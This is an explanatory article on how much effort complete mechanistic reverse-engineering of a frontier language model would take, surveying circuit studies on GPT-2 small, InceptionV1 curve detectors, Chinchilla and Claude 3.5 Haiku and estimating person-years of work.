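# How Much Work It Would Take to Reverse-Engineer a Frontier AI Model Completely, and Whether Automation Could Do It

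## What would it mean to reverse-engineer a model completely?

Reverse-engineering something means recovering its design from the finished product, as a programmer does when turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, and reverse-engineering it means finding out what computation those numbers carry out. Complete reverse engineering would explain every working part of the network and how the parts together produce its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks from the inside, has so far explained fragments of models. Nobody has fully explained a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time), which today contains hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers.

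The ambition took shape around 2018, when Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team for some years, began trying to explain neurons in image-recognition networks from the weights that connect them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, had already compared the goal to reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that people could read. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah mainly wanted developers to be able to audit a model before releasing it. They might also design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and correct how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. A more distant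 hope was to gain knowledge from what a network had learned about the world without ever letting it act.

Completeness matters for auditing. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) wanted to be able to say that a model would never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. The best way Olah could see to establish this was to show that nothing inside the model could take part in doing it, and missing even one rarely active part would invalidate the argument. The field as a whole never committed to this programme. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the pursuit of complete understanding as one of six research orientations, alongside a pragmatic one that starts from particular safety tasks.

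### How a transformer works, and why it has no documentation

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents it. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them.

A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a "query" at the current position, compares it with "keys" at other positions, and brings back a mixture of "values" in which the best matches weigh most. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each position separately. If h stands for the vectors entering a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer computes:

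h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. After the last layer, the model converts the running vector into a probability for every possible next token. Each component only adds to the running vector, so the final vector is a sum of separate contributions, which is a large part of why researchers think they can take a transformer apart.

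The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ and similar numbers in the attention heads and embeddings. They stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes with those weights when it processes a particular text, and they change with every token.

A model's weights are set by training, not chosen by people. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, in Quanta Magazine, explains that the weights start as random values. The model then predicts the next word trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely. Olah compares this with ordinary software, where people write a plan, turn it into source code and compile that into a binary. Training goes straight from the goal to the weights, which are the counterpart of the binary, so the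 model never had any source code.

Someone who has a model's weights can read every one of them and record every activation, and still be unable to predict what the model will do with a new prompt. They also can't reliably guess the model's method from the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

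### Neurons, features and circuits

An analysis has to divide the network into parts, and it can do so in more than one way. The most obvious part is the neuron, one hidden unit in a feed-forward block. In the formula above, one row of W₁ determines what the neuron responds to, σ turns the response into a single number, and one column of W₂ determines what the neuron adds to the running vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, that adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.

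The texts that activate that neuron make it look polysemantic, meaning that it appears to respond to several unrelated things, but judging by its output, it does one job. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that Olah and colleagues studied, and appeared to respond to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One of those colleagues, Cammarata, has since changed position, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this and other standard examples. Polysemantic neurons would make a model more work to reverse-engineer because meanings multiply along connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, that single connection represents 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine individually.

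The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction with only a little interference, provided that few features occur together. Superposition does occur in toy models, where Olah describes networks packing five features into two dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis in large language models.

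A feature, then, is a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for one property of the input or one step of the computation. One example is a direction that makes a chatbot more likely to refuse a request when researchers add it to the activations, and less likely when they take it away. The standard tool for finding features without knowing in advance what to look for is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as

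h ≈ Dz

where D is a large dictionary of directions and z gives the strength of each. Training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. A dictionary might hold 32,768 directions, say, of which 32 are active at any one token.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so each neuron kept only a few connections. In one of these models they found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections that closes a quotation with the right kind of mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening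 mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, which makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark.

Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means switching off a part, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and seeing what changes. Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuits at its average activation, and the models still performed the tasks. Performance fell severely when they instead ablated the circuits and left everything else running. But ablation can make an important part look dispensable, because other components may compensate when it is disabled. Quanta Magazine describes cases of this "self-repair".

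Even a well-tested circuit is far from a complete account of a model. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing quotations uses 9 of them. A complete account would also have to explain what the other 32 contribute, and do the same for the connections of every other component in the model.

### Three levels of completeness

"Complete" can mean several things of very different difficulty, and estimates of the work make little sense without saying which one they concern.

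- Level 1: every part has a description in words.
- Level 2: the descriptions are good enough to stand in for the parts. Someone could predict each part's activity from its description, feed the predictions back into the model, and lose little performance.
- Level 3: the account also explains how the parts interact, so that someone could rewrite the whole network as readable code.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) shows how wide the gap between the first two levels can be. Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder to imitate the feed-forward block in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a block's output from its input. Theirs had 32,768 parts, with 32 active at a time. They reached level 1 for the block through automated labelling, in which a language model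 read texts that activated each part and wrote a one-sentence description of it.

Next they replaced the machinery that computes the parts' activity with the descriptions. Llama 3 Instruct 8B, another open language model, read each description along with a passage of text and rated from zero to ten how active the part should be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings to match the usual spread of activity and fed them back into Pythia. Pythia then predicted text about as badly as it did with the block's output set to zero. Its error matched that of a version of Pythia 10 to 15 per cent of the way through training.

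The descriptions were too loose. They predicted fairly well when a part would be active, but poorly when it would not. Only 32 of 32,768 parts are active at once, so a rater who is right about 99 per cent of the inactive ones still raises more than 300 false alarms, ten times the number of real activations. The measured accuracy on inactive parts was around 80 per cent, or about 6,500 false alarms per token. Coverage can mean the share of a model's parts that an explanation accounts for, or the share of its measured performance. Here it was 100 per cent by the first measure and close to zero by the second.

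Some of the damage came from the transcoder, which on its own had already raised Pythia's error to that of a version a quarter of the way through training. One-sentence descriptions and a rater of 8 billion parameters are also a weak combination by current standards. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have since had AI agents describe neurons, used this kind of simulation as one of several tests, and concluded that neurons are predictable. The Pythia experiment still shows that a full set of labels can be worth very little, so anyone who claims to have "explained" millions of features needs to say at what level.

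Level 3 has been reached only on a small scale. Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, worked out how earlier line and curve detectors feed them, and then set all the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original, although they noted many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. This kind of understanding also lets researchers predict what a model will do. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models determines how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list should dilute the average, and the model failed as predicted when they tested it.

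Olah regards a model's weights as code that lacks meaningful names, so making it readable means naming its parts rather than translating it into Python. Once we know which neurons detect windows and wheels, for example, we can read the weights of a car detector directly, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. It is uncertain whether everything in a large model can be named. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which people have no words.

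### Four kinds of cost

Sharkey and colleagues break reverse engineering into three steps: dividing the network into parts, describing them, and testing the descriptions. If a test fails, the researcher revises the division or the description, so a project may repeat each step several times. Machines can do much of this, but people have to do some of it. The total work therefore has four parts, the three steps and the human labor, which grow at different rates.

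The compute needed to divide a model into parts depends on the kind of part. Neurons are already in the network, so finding them takes no extra compute. Learned features require training a second network, such as a transcoder. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens of text to train the transcoder for a single block of a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

Compute for describing grows with the number of parts, since a language model has to read examples and write a text for each.

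The work of checking grows faster, because every description needs testing on many passages. With 32,768 parts and 10,000 passages, Paulo and Belrose needed 327 million predictions for one block. They expected ten times as many passages to improve the result but lacked the resources to test this. Level 3 adds the connections between parts. Two neighbouring layers with 32,768 parts each have about a billion possible pairs between them, even if few of them matter.

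Human time is the hardest resource to estimate. The usual unit is the person-year, taken here as 2,000 hours. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had picked for their apparent simplicity, in models built to be easy to interpret. By 2020, Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours, or at least a person-year or two, studying individual neurons, and wrote that they had only begun to understand a single vision model. Among language models, the closest reference point is GPT-2 small, which researchers have been working to reverse-engineer for years.

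## How far did years of work on GPT-2 small get?

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, for a total of 144 heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in all. About 39 million of the parameters are embeddings for tokens and positions. Of the other 85 million, two thirds are in the feed-forward blocks and one third are in the attention heads, although researchers have focused mostly on the heads.

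GPT-2 small became the field's standard test model for practical reasons. Anyone can download its weights, and it writes recognisable English, which toy models do not. It is also small enough for experiments that rerun a model thousands of times with one part changed. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) give this as their reason for choosing it in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, though they acknowledge that they had to design an easy task because the model is weak at mathematics. The existing results then became another reason to use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it partly to allow comparison with earlier work, and *IBCircuit* (2026) calls it "a classical model typically studied from a circuit's perspective".

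### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in any language model. The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple procedure solves it: list the names so far, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

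Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. For each sentence, they subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

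To find the heads responsible, the researchers introduced a method called path patching. They take a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that it has no correct answer. They then run the model on the original sentence, but replace what a chosen head sends to one chosen destination with what that head produced on the second sentence. The head's original output still reaches everything else. If the logit difference drops sharply, the route from the head to that destination was carrying information needed for the task.

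They began at the output and worked backwards:

1. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 did most to raise the right answer directly. They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Two more heads do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to. These are the negative name movers.
2. Next came the question of why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Patching the routes into their queries picked out four heads in layers 7 and 8. Without the signal from these S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), the name movers attend more to "John".
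3. The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the word just after the first "John", which they can find because previous token heads have copied information about each word to the position that follows it.
4. Finally, the researchers switched off all three name movers to check that they had missed nothing. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over the job.

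In total, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. This account is specific enough that we can use it to predict where the model should fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name the higher probability in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When they inserted another mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

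### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) is that of the circuit alone, with every head outside the circuit fixed at its average output on the three-name sentences.

- Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.
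- Completeness requires the two to stay close when the same set of heads K is removed from both, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the effect they were trying to explain.
- Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter once some set of other heads is gone. All 26 passed, though the weakest contributed only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

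The failed completeness test means that the model has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. Wang and colleagues also built a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's.

They also did not work out what the feed-forward blocks do. Switching off any single block after the first did little harm, but switching off all of them at once made the task impossible, so the blocks do something necessary that nobody had identified. The researchers also did not know what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

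The 87 per cent figure depended on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the ablation. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from one random three-name sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence. Averaging before taking a percentage also gave a lower figure than taking percentages first. No two of the seven circuit studies they compared had used the same procedure.

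Some of this disagreement is about what the circuit should explain, rather than how the model works. Replacing a head's output with an average preserves information that all the sentences share, such as that a name should come next. Setting the output to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must then include the parts that work out that a name is due. Miller and colleagues tested automatic search on tiny transformers whose algorithms they already knew, and found that it recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the search and the reference circuit were based on the same kind of ablation.

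The variation between individual sentences is harder to dismiss. The circuit matches the model on average, but its score is far too high or far too low on many single prompts, and a few scores reach tens of thousands of per cent. An explanation of how the model completes these sentences should work on most of them individually.

Four years later, researchers are still working on the same circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) swapped the outputs of heads between prompts at the last position only, and found that three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough to account for the behaviour by that test. This is consistent with the figure of 26, because fewer heads control which name the model picks than are needed for the whole task, but it shows how much the size of the circuit depends on the test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026)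 used automatic methods to find circuits for different versions of the task. One circuit, found on sentences with Mary's name first, had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the names in the other order. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the published circuit also accounts for the model's mistakes.

### Comparing years and suppressing copies

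Hanna and colleagues chose a task that GPT-2 small performs mainly in its feed-forward blocks. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model puts most of its probability on endings above 32. They used path patching to trace this behaviour to seven attention heads and the feed-forward blocks of the last four layers. The heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last three blocks raise the scores of later years. To test this circuit, they fed the rest of the model a version of the sentence with the start year changed to end in 01, which should push it towards wrong answers. The model kept 89.5 per cent of its performance.

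Hanna and colleagues then examined individual neurons, which the IOI study had not done. In the block they examined most closely, most of the 3,072 neurons made almost no difference to the task. No single neuron can compare two years, because a neuron always changes the output scores in the same pattern and can only vary the strength. Adding up the effects of the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of the comparison, and including more made it sharper. Hanna and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive answer to how the blocks arrive at the right mixture of neuron strengths. The orderly way in which the model represents years seemed to be at most part of the explanation, because removing the start-year information they could read with a linear method reduced performance only from about 82 to 65 per cent.

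Their circuit also runs when it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same parts and wrongly predicts years after 32, so the circuit explains one of the model's errors as well as its correct answers.

Both studies covered only the behaviour of heads on one kind of sentence. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) instead tried to explain what one head does on all text. It 

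studied head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. It had seemed odd that a model would contain a head that lowers the score of the right answer. The paper found that the head reduces excessive copying of earlier words in general. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

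To measure how much of the head this covers, they deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of the word it attends to, and only for the 5 per cent of earlier words that the model was most strongly predicting. Then they compared how far the model's predictions drifted from the original (D_kept) with the drift when they removed the head's direct effect entirely (D_removed):

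effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed = 76.9 per cent

This is one of the few figures for GPT-2 small that covers ordinary text rather than a single template. It is still generous, because the ablation keeps the head's own computation of how strongly to act, which McDougall and colleagues do not explain. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue between researchers, one participant puts the figure at 30 to 40 per cent when the head's real queries are replaced with a more specific account of them.

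Copy suppression also helps explain self-repair after an ablation. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, and some of the lost performance comes back. This accounts for 39 per cent of the repair on the IOI task. The backup heads work differently. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) re-examines whether "repair" is the right description for what happens in the same heads.

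### From single circuits to every head

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a small team (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention layer. For each of the model's 144 heads, Krzyzanowski inspected the ten features that the head contributed to most. Heads in the first four layers deal mostly with single words and short phrases. The middle layers deal with more abstract themes, such as reasoning and justification, and the last layer returns mainly to grammar.

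Only 14 heads appeared to have a single role, so about 90 per cent do at least two unrelated things. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits from earlier in a text and also helps to complete web addresses. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this without the autoencoder by showing that ablating head 10.2 harmed performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer. Head 10.2 is also one of the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, so finding a head's role in one circuit isn't enough to explain everything the head does.

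The autoencoders also answered a question that Wang and colleagues had left open. The S-inhibition heads receive a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but nobody knew how the model encoded that position. The features suggested that the signal records whether the name came before or after the word "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by changing the names and their positions while preserving their order around "and", and 93 per cent of the effect survived. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43 per cent of the effect survived.

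A survey like this describes what the heads write but not what determines where they attend, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied where heads attend in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They gave a language model examples of each head's attention pattern and had it write short Python programs to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. For GPT-2 small, the best program for each head overlapped with the real pattern by 69 per cent on average.

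Programs have an advantage over descriptions in words because researchers can substitute them for the model's real attention patterns. Hayes and colleagues could replace 30 to 40 per cent of heads, starting with the best matched, without significantly hurting results on multiple-choice tests. But many of GPT-2's heads attend mostly to the first token, which may be close to doing nothing. On those tests, deleting heads in the same order did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly half were gone. Replacement preserved the model's word predictions better than deletion did, so the programs capture something real, but the heads that were easy to replace mostly mattered little. For 96 per cent of heads, the best program was written by the language model for a different head, which makes it doubtful that each program describes what is particular to its head.

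### Has anyone tried to explain the whole model?

*Simply reverse engineering* is one person's attempt to work through GPT-2 small by hand, from the first layer up, using the weights and avoiding both training data and earlier research. The stated aim is to "understand gpt2 before AGI", but the write-up covers only the embeddings and the attention heads of the first layer. It shows, for instance, that the model keeps information about a token's position in about 55 of the 768 numbers in each vector, almost separate from information about the token itself. The first feed-forward block was to follow "eventually".

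Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a more automated method to study the feed-forward blocks. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, its researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the input of one block and contribute to the output of that block and all later ones. It had 589,824 features, sixteen for every neuron in the model. Its token accuracy was 59 per cent, so it failed to capture a large part of what the blocks do. The researchers used it to trace a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, and the result only partly agreed with the circuit from Hanna and colleagues. Some features responded to larger numbers across dates, prices and percentages. Others promoted late years regardless of the start year, unlike the neurons in the earlier study, and the researchers did not settle why.

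Work on the neurons has barely begun. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined the last feed-forward block and interpreted 27 of its neurons as a kind of switch that determines whether the block changes a prediction. The roughly 3,040 neurons that the switch controls "remain opaque".

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mapped connections between heads by testing 28,512 possible links, three for each pair of heads in different layers, and selecting 1,051 of them. The median link spans five layers. The method used no information about the IOI circuit, so it is reassuring that two of the three name movers fell into the same cluster as the induction heads. The map shows where information may flow, but researchers still have to find out what that information is.

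No AI agent appears to have attempted the whole model either. The known circuits are a poor test of whether one could succeed, because the answers are in the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recited the main parts of the IOI circuit, though it credited the work to the wrong company.

### Adding up the coverage

The table sets these results against the three levels of completeness.

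| | Level 1: described in words | Level 2: description can replace the part | Level 3: interactions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 attention heads | All of them briefly; about 30 have a tested role in the IOI or greater-than circuit | One head, for 77 per cent of its direct effect, or 30 to 40 per cent on a stricter test; rough programs for where every head attends | Partial accounts of two narrow tasks; a map of 1,051 links |
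| 36,864 neurons | Fewer than 40 in the two studies above that went down to neurons | None by hand | A rough sum of ten neurons on one task |

The neuron figures are for careful work by hand, and studies of neurons that recur in retrained copies of GPT-2 add to them. There are also many automated labels. Neuronpedia, a public library of features, lists 24,576 features for the attention output of one layer of GPT-2 small, with machine-written labels such as "people's names". The experiment on Pythia showed that such labels can cover every part and still predict very little.

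The two best-known percentages, 87 for IOI and 89.5 for greater-than, come from tests in which the heads inside the circuit kept running on their original weights. The scores show that researchers found the right parts of the model, but they would have been the same if nobody had understood what those heads were doing, so they don't belong under level 2. The tests that replaced a part with a human-readable explanation are the copy suppression study and the attention programs, and neither comes close to covering the whole model. There is no figure for how much of its performance on ordinary text GPT-2 small would keep if every part were replaced by its explanation.

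The total amount of work is also hard to estimate, because the papers don't report hours. The studies of IOI, greater-than, copy suppression and the 144 heads have 14 authors between them. Notes in three of the papers indicate that two or three people did most of the work on each, and the IOI study was probably similar. That suggests about ten stints, counting one person's work on one study as a stint. If each lasted three to nine months full-time, the four studies took 2.5 to 7.5 person-years. The later re-examinations and the work on new tools could easily double or triple that, but this is a guess.

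### Is it a fair yardstick?

This record probably makes the job look harder than it is. Hardly anyone was trying to explain the whole model. Most researchers wanted to understand one behaviour or test one method, and they kept returning to Mary and John because it helps to test a new method on a case where the answer is partly known. They also had to invent their tools along the way. Path patching did not exist before the IOI study, and researchers quickly resolved the puzzle about "and" once sparse autoencoders were available. By 2026, Hayes and colleagues could produce programs for 1,664 heads in four models for about $150. Larger models may not always be harder to explain, either. The programs matched the heads of GPT-2 small at 69 per cent and those of Llama-3B at 79 per cent, although Llama-3B is more than twenty times as large.

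But a model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times as large as GPT-2 small. Researchers also picked behaviours they expected to be simple, with answers they could check at a glance. Even so, the explanation of the best-studied behaviour failed its own completeness test, and the number of heads involved is uncertain. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.

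A more capable model also needs a more accurate explanation. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, written when GPT-4 was the strongest model, one participant points out that GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a model with its parts ablated, because most of the gain in predicting text comes from basic things like grammar. An explanation that recovers 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what GPT-2 could also do. By this participant's rough estimate, even recovering 98 per cent would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. Another participant replies that GPT-4's advantage may lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly, and that some of the measured loss may come from crude ablations rather than gaps in understanding. This second participant still doubts that anyone will reach 99 per cent, because models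 are probably large piles of interacting rules of thumb.

The second set of reasons matters more for levels 2 and 3, and the first matters more for level 1. One person wrote rough descriptions of every head as part of one project, and machines can now write them at very little cost. Tested explanations have not become similarly easy to produce. Several person-years of work produced incomplete accounts of two narrow behaviours and most of one head. Nobody has organised a serious attempt to explain all of GPT-2 small with current tools, so how much work the rest would take is unknown even for this model.

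## How many person-years would a frontier model take by hand?

Nobody has finished explaining GPT-2 small, so there is no total time to scale up to a frontier model. A rougher approach is to multiply the time people spent on particular findings in other networks by the number of parts in a frontier model. Three projects give some indication of those times.

### Ten neurons in an image model

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of InceptionV1's curve detectors, all in the same layer. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle, with some gaps. The researchers first estimated that they would need a week to understand these neurons, but they spent months.

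Much of the work was ruling out other explanations. For instance, many of the images that most strongly activate one of the neurons show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers traced its responses back to the neurons in the previous layer that caused them, and drew artificial curves of different sizes and angles to see which activated it most strongly. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. After hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. The images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. The researchers think the rest is probably a mixture of labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

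*Curve Detectors* (2020) says that studying ten neurons took months, but it doesn't give the hours. If one or two people worked full-time for three to six months, the total is 500 to 2,000 hours, or 50 to 200 hours per neuron. The researchers had originally estimated a week, or four hours per neuron. Some of the time went into techniques that other researchers could reuse, and some contributed to a sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), on how earlier layers build the detectors. The researchers still could not explain why curve detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, and they wrote that a complete investigation would take a book.

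People examining InceptionV1 one neuron at a time had also missed some of its curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and found additional ones that fill some of the gaps.

Cammarata and colleagues didn't think this was a reason to despair. They had understood the basics of the family at first glance, as they had with neuron families at other depths of the network. A glance takes perhaps a minute, so the time needed for one neuron varied by a factor of several thousand depending on how much they wanted to know.

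### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

The curve detectors sit near the input of a small network, where people can follow every connection back to the image. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small.

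A model that has identified the right answer to such a question must still give the matching letter, which smaller models do poorly. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26 per cent, about chance, when it had to give the letter, and 32 per cent when scored on the text of the answer. The full model scored 68 per cent on letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla finds the letter, not how it identifies the answer.

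They measured how much each of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward blocks directly raised the score of the right letter relative to the other three. Only 45 of these components, 32 heads and 13 blocks, accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. To check them, they ran the model on one question but replaced the activations of all 45 components with those from another question that had a different answer. The model then mostly gave the letter that was right for the other question.

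The most interesting of the 45 components are attention heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads pick out "the Nth item in a list". They found that they could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, which seemed to support this simple explanation. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance they were supposed to account for, so part of what the heads represent is specific to the usual four letters. They wrote the heads' algorithm as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that the names in it were only approximately correct. They left the neurons inside the 13 feed-forward blocks for future work.

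Nanda, one of the paper's seven authors but not a main contributor, wrote in a post introducing it that nothing fundamental had broken at this scale, but that the project had still been "a many month manual slog". If that means two people worked for six to twelve months, they spent an average of 44 to 89 hours on each of the 45 components and produced a partial account of what those components do on one kind of question.

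That is close to the range for the curve neurons, although Chinchilla is a far larger network of a different type. Nanda guessed that models are about equally messy at all sizes. If he is right, the time per part needn't rise much as models grow, and most of the extra work in a frontier model comes from the number of parts. Two rough figures aren't enough to establish that, and both depend on guesses about what "months" meant.

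### A few hours per prompt

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, starts from a prompt instead of a part. The aim is to find the main steps by which a model gets from one particular text to its next word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, at that time the company's lightweight commercial model. The method works as follows:

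1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's feed-forward blocks. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run a prompt through this replacement. Wherever it fails to match the original, they add a correction, which they can't interpret. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and treat them as fixed.
3. A program calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, which the program prunes to its most important nodes and connections.
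4. A person reads texts that activate the remaining features, labels them, and groups those with related meanings.
5. The researchers suppress or inject these groups in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut also links Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

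Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that analyzing a prompt takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt has only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each prompt takes three hours, whether or not the analysis succeeds, each satisfying explanation takes about twelve hours. This doesn't include the work of building the tools, and the paper has 27 authors.

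Those twelve hours also yield only a partial explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. The Dallas graph doesn't show what the Texas features do in a recipe or a legal contract.

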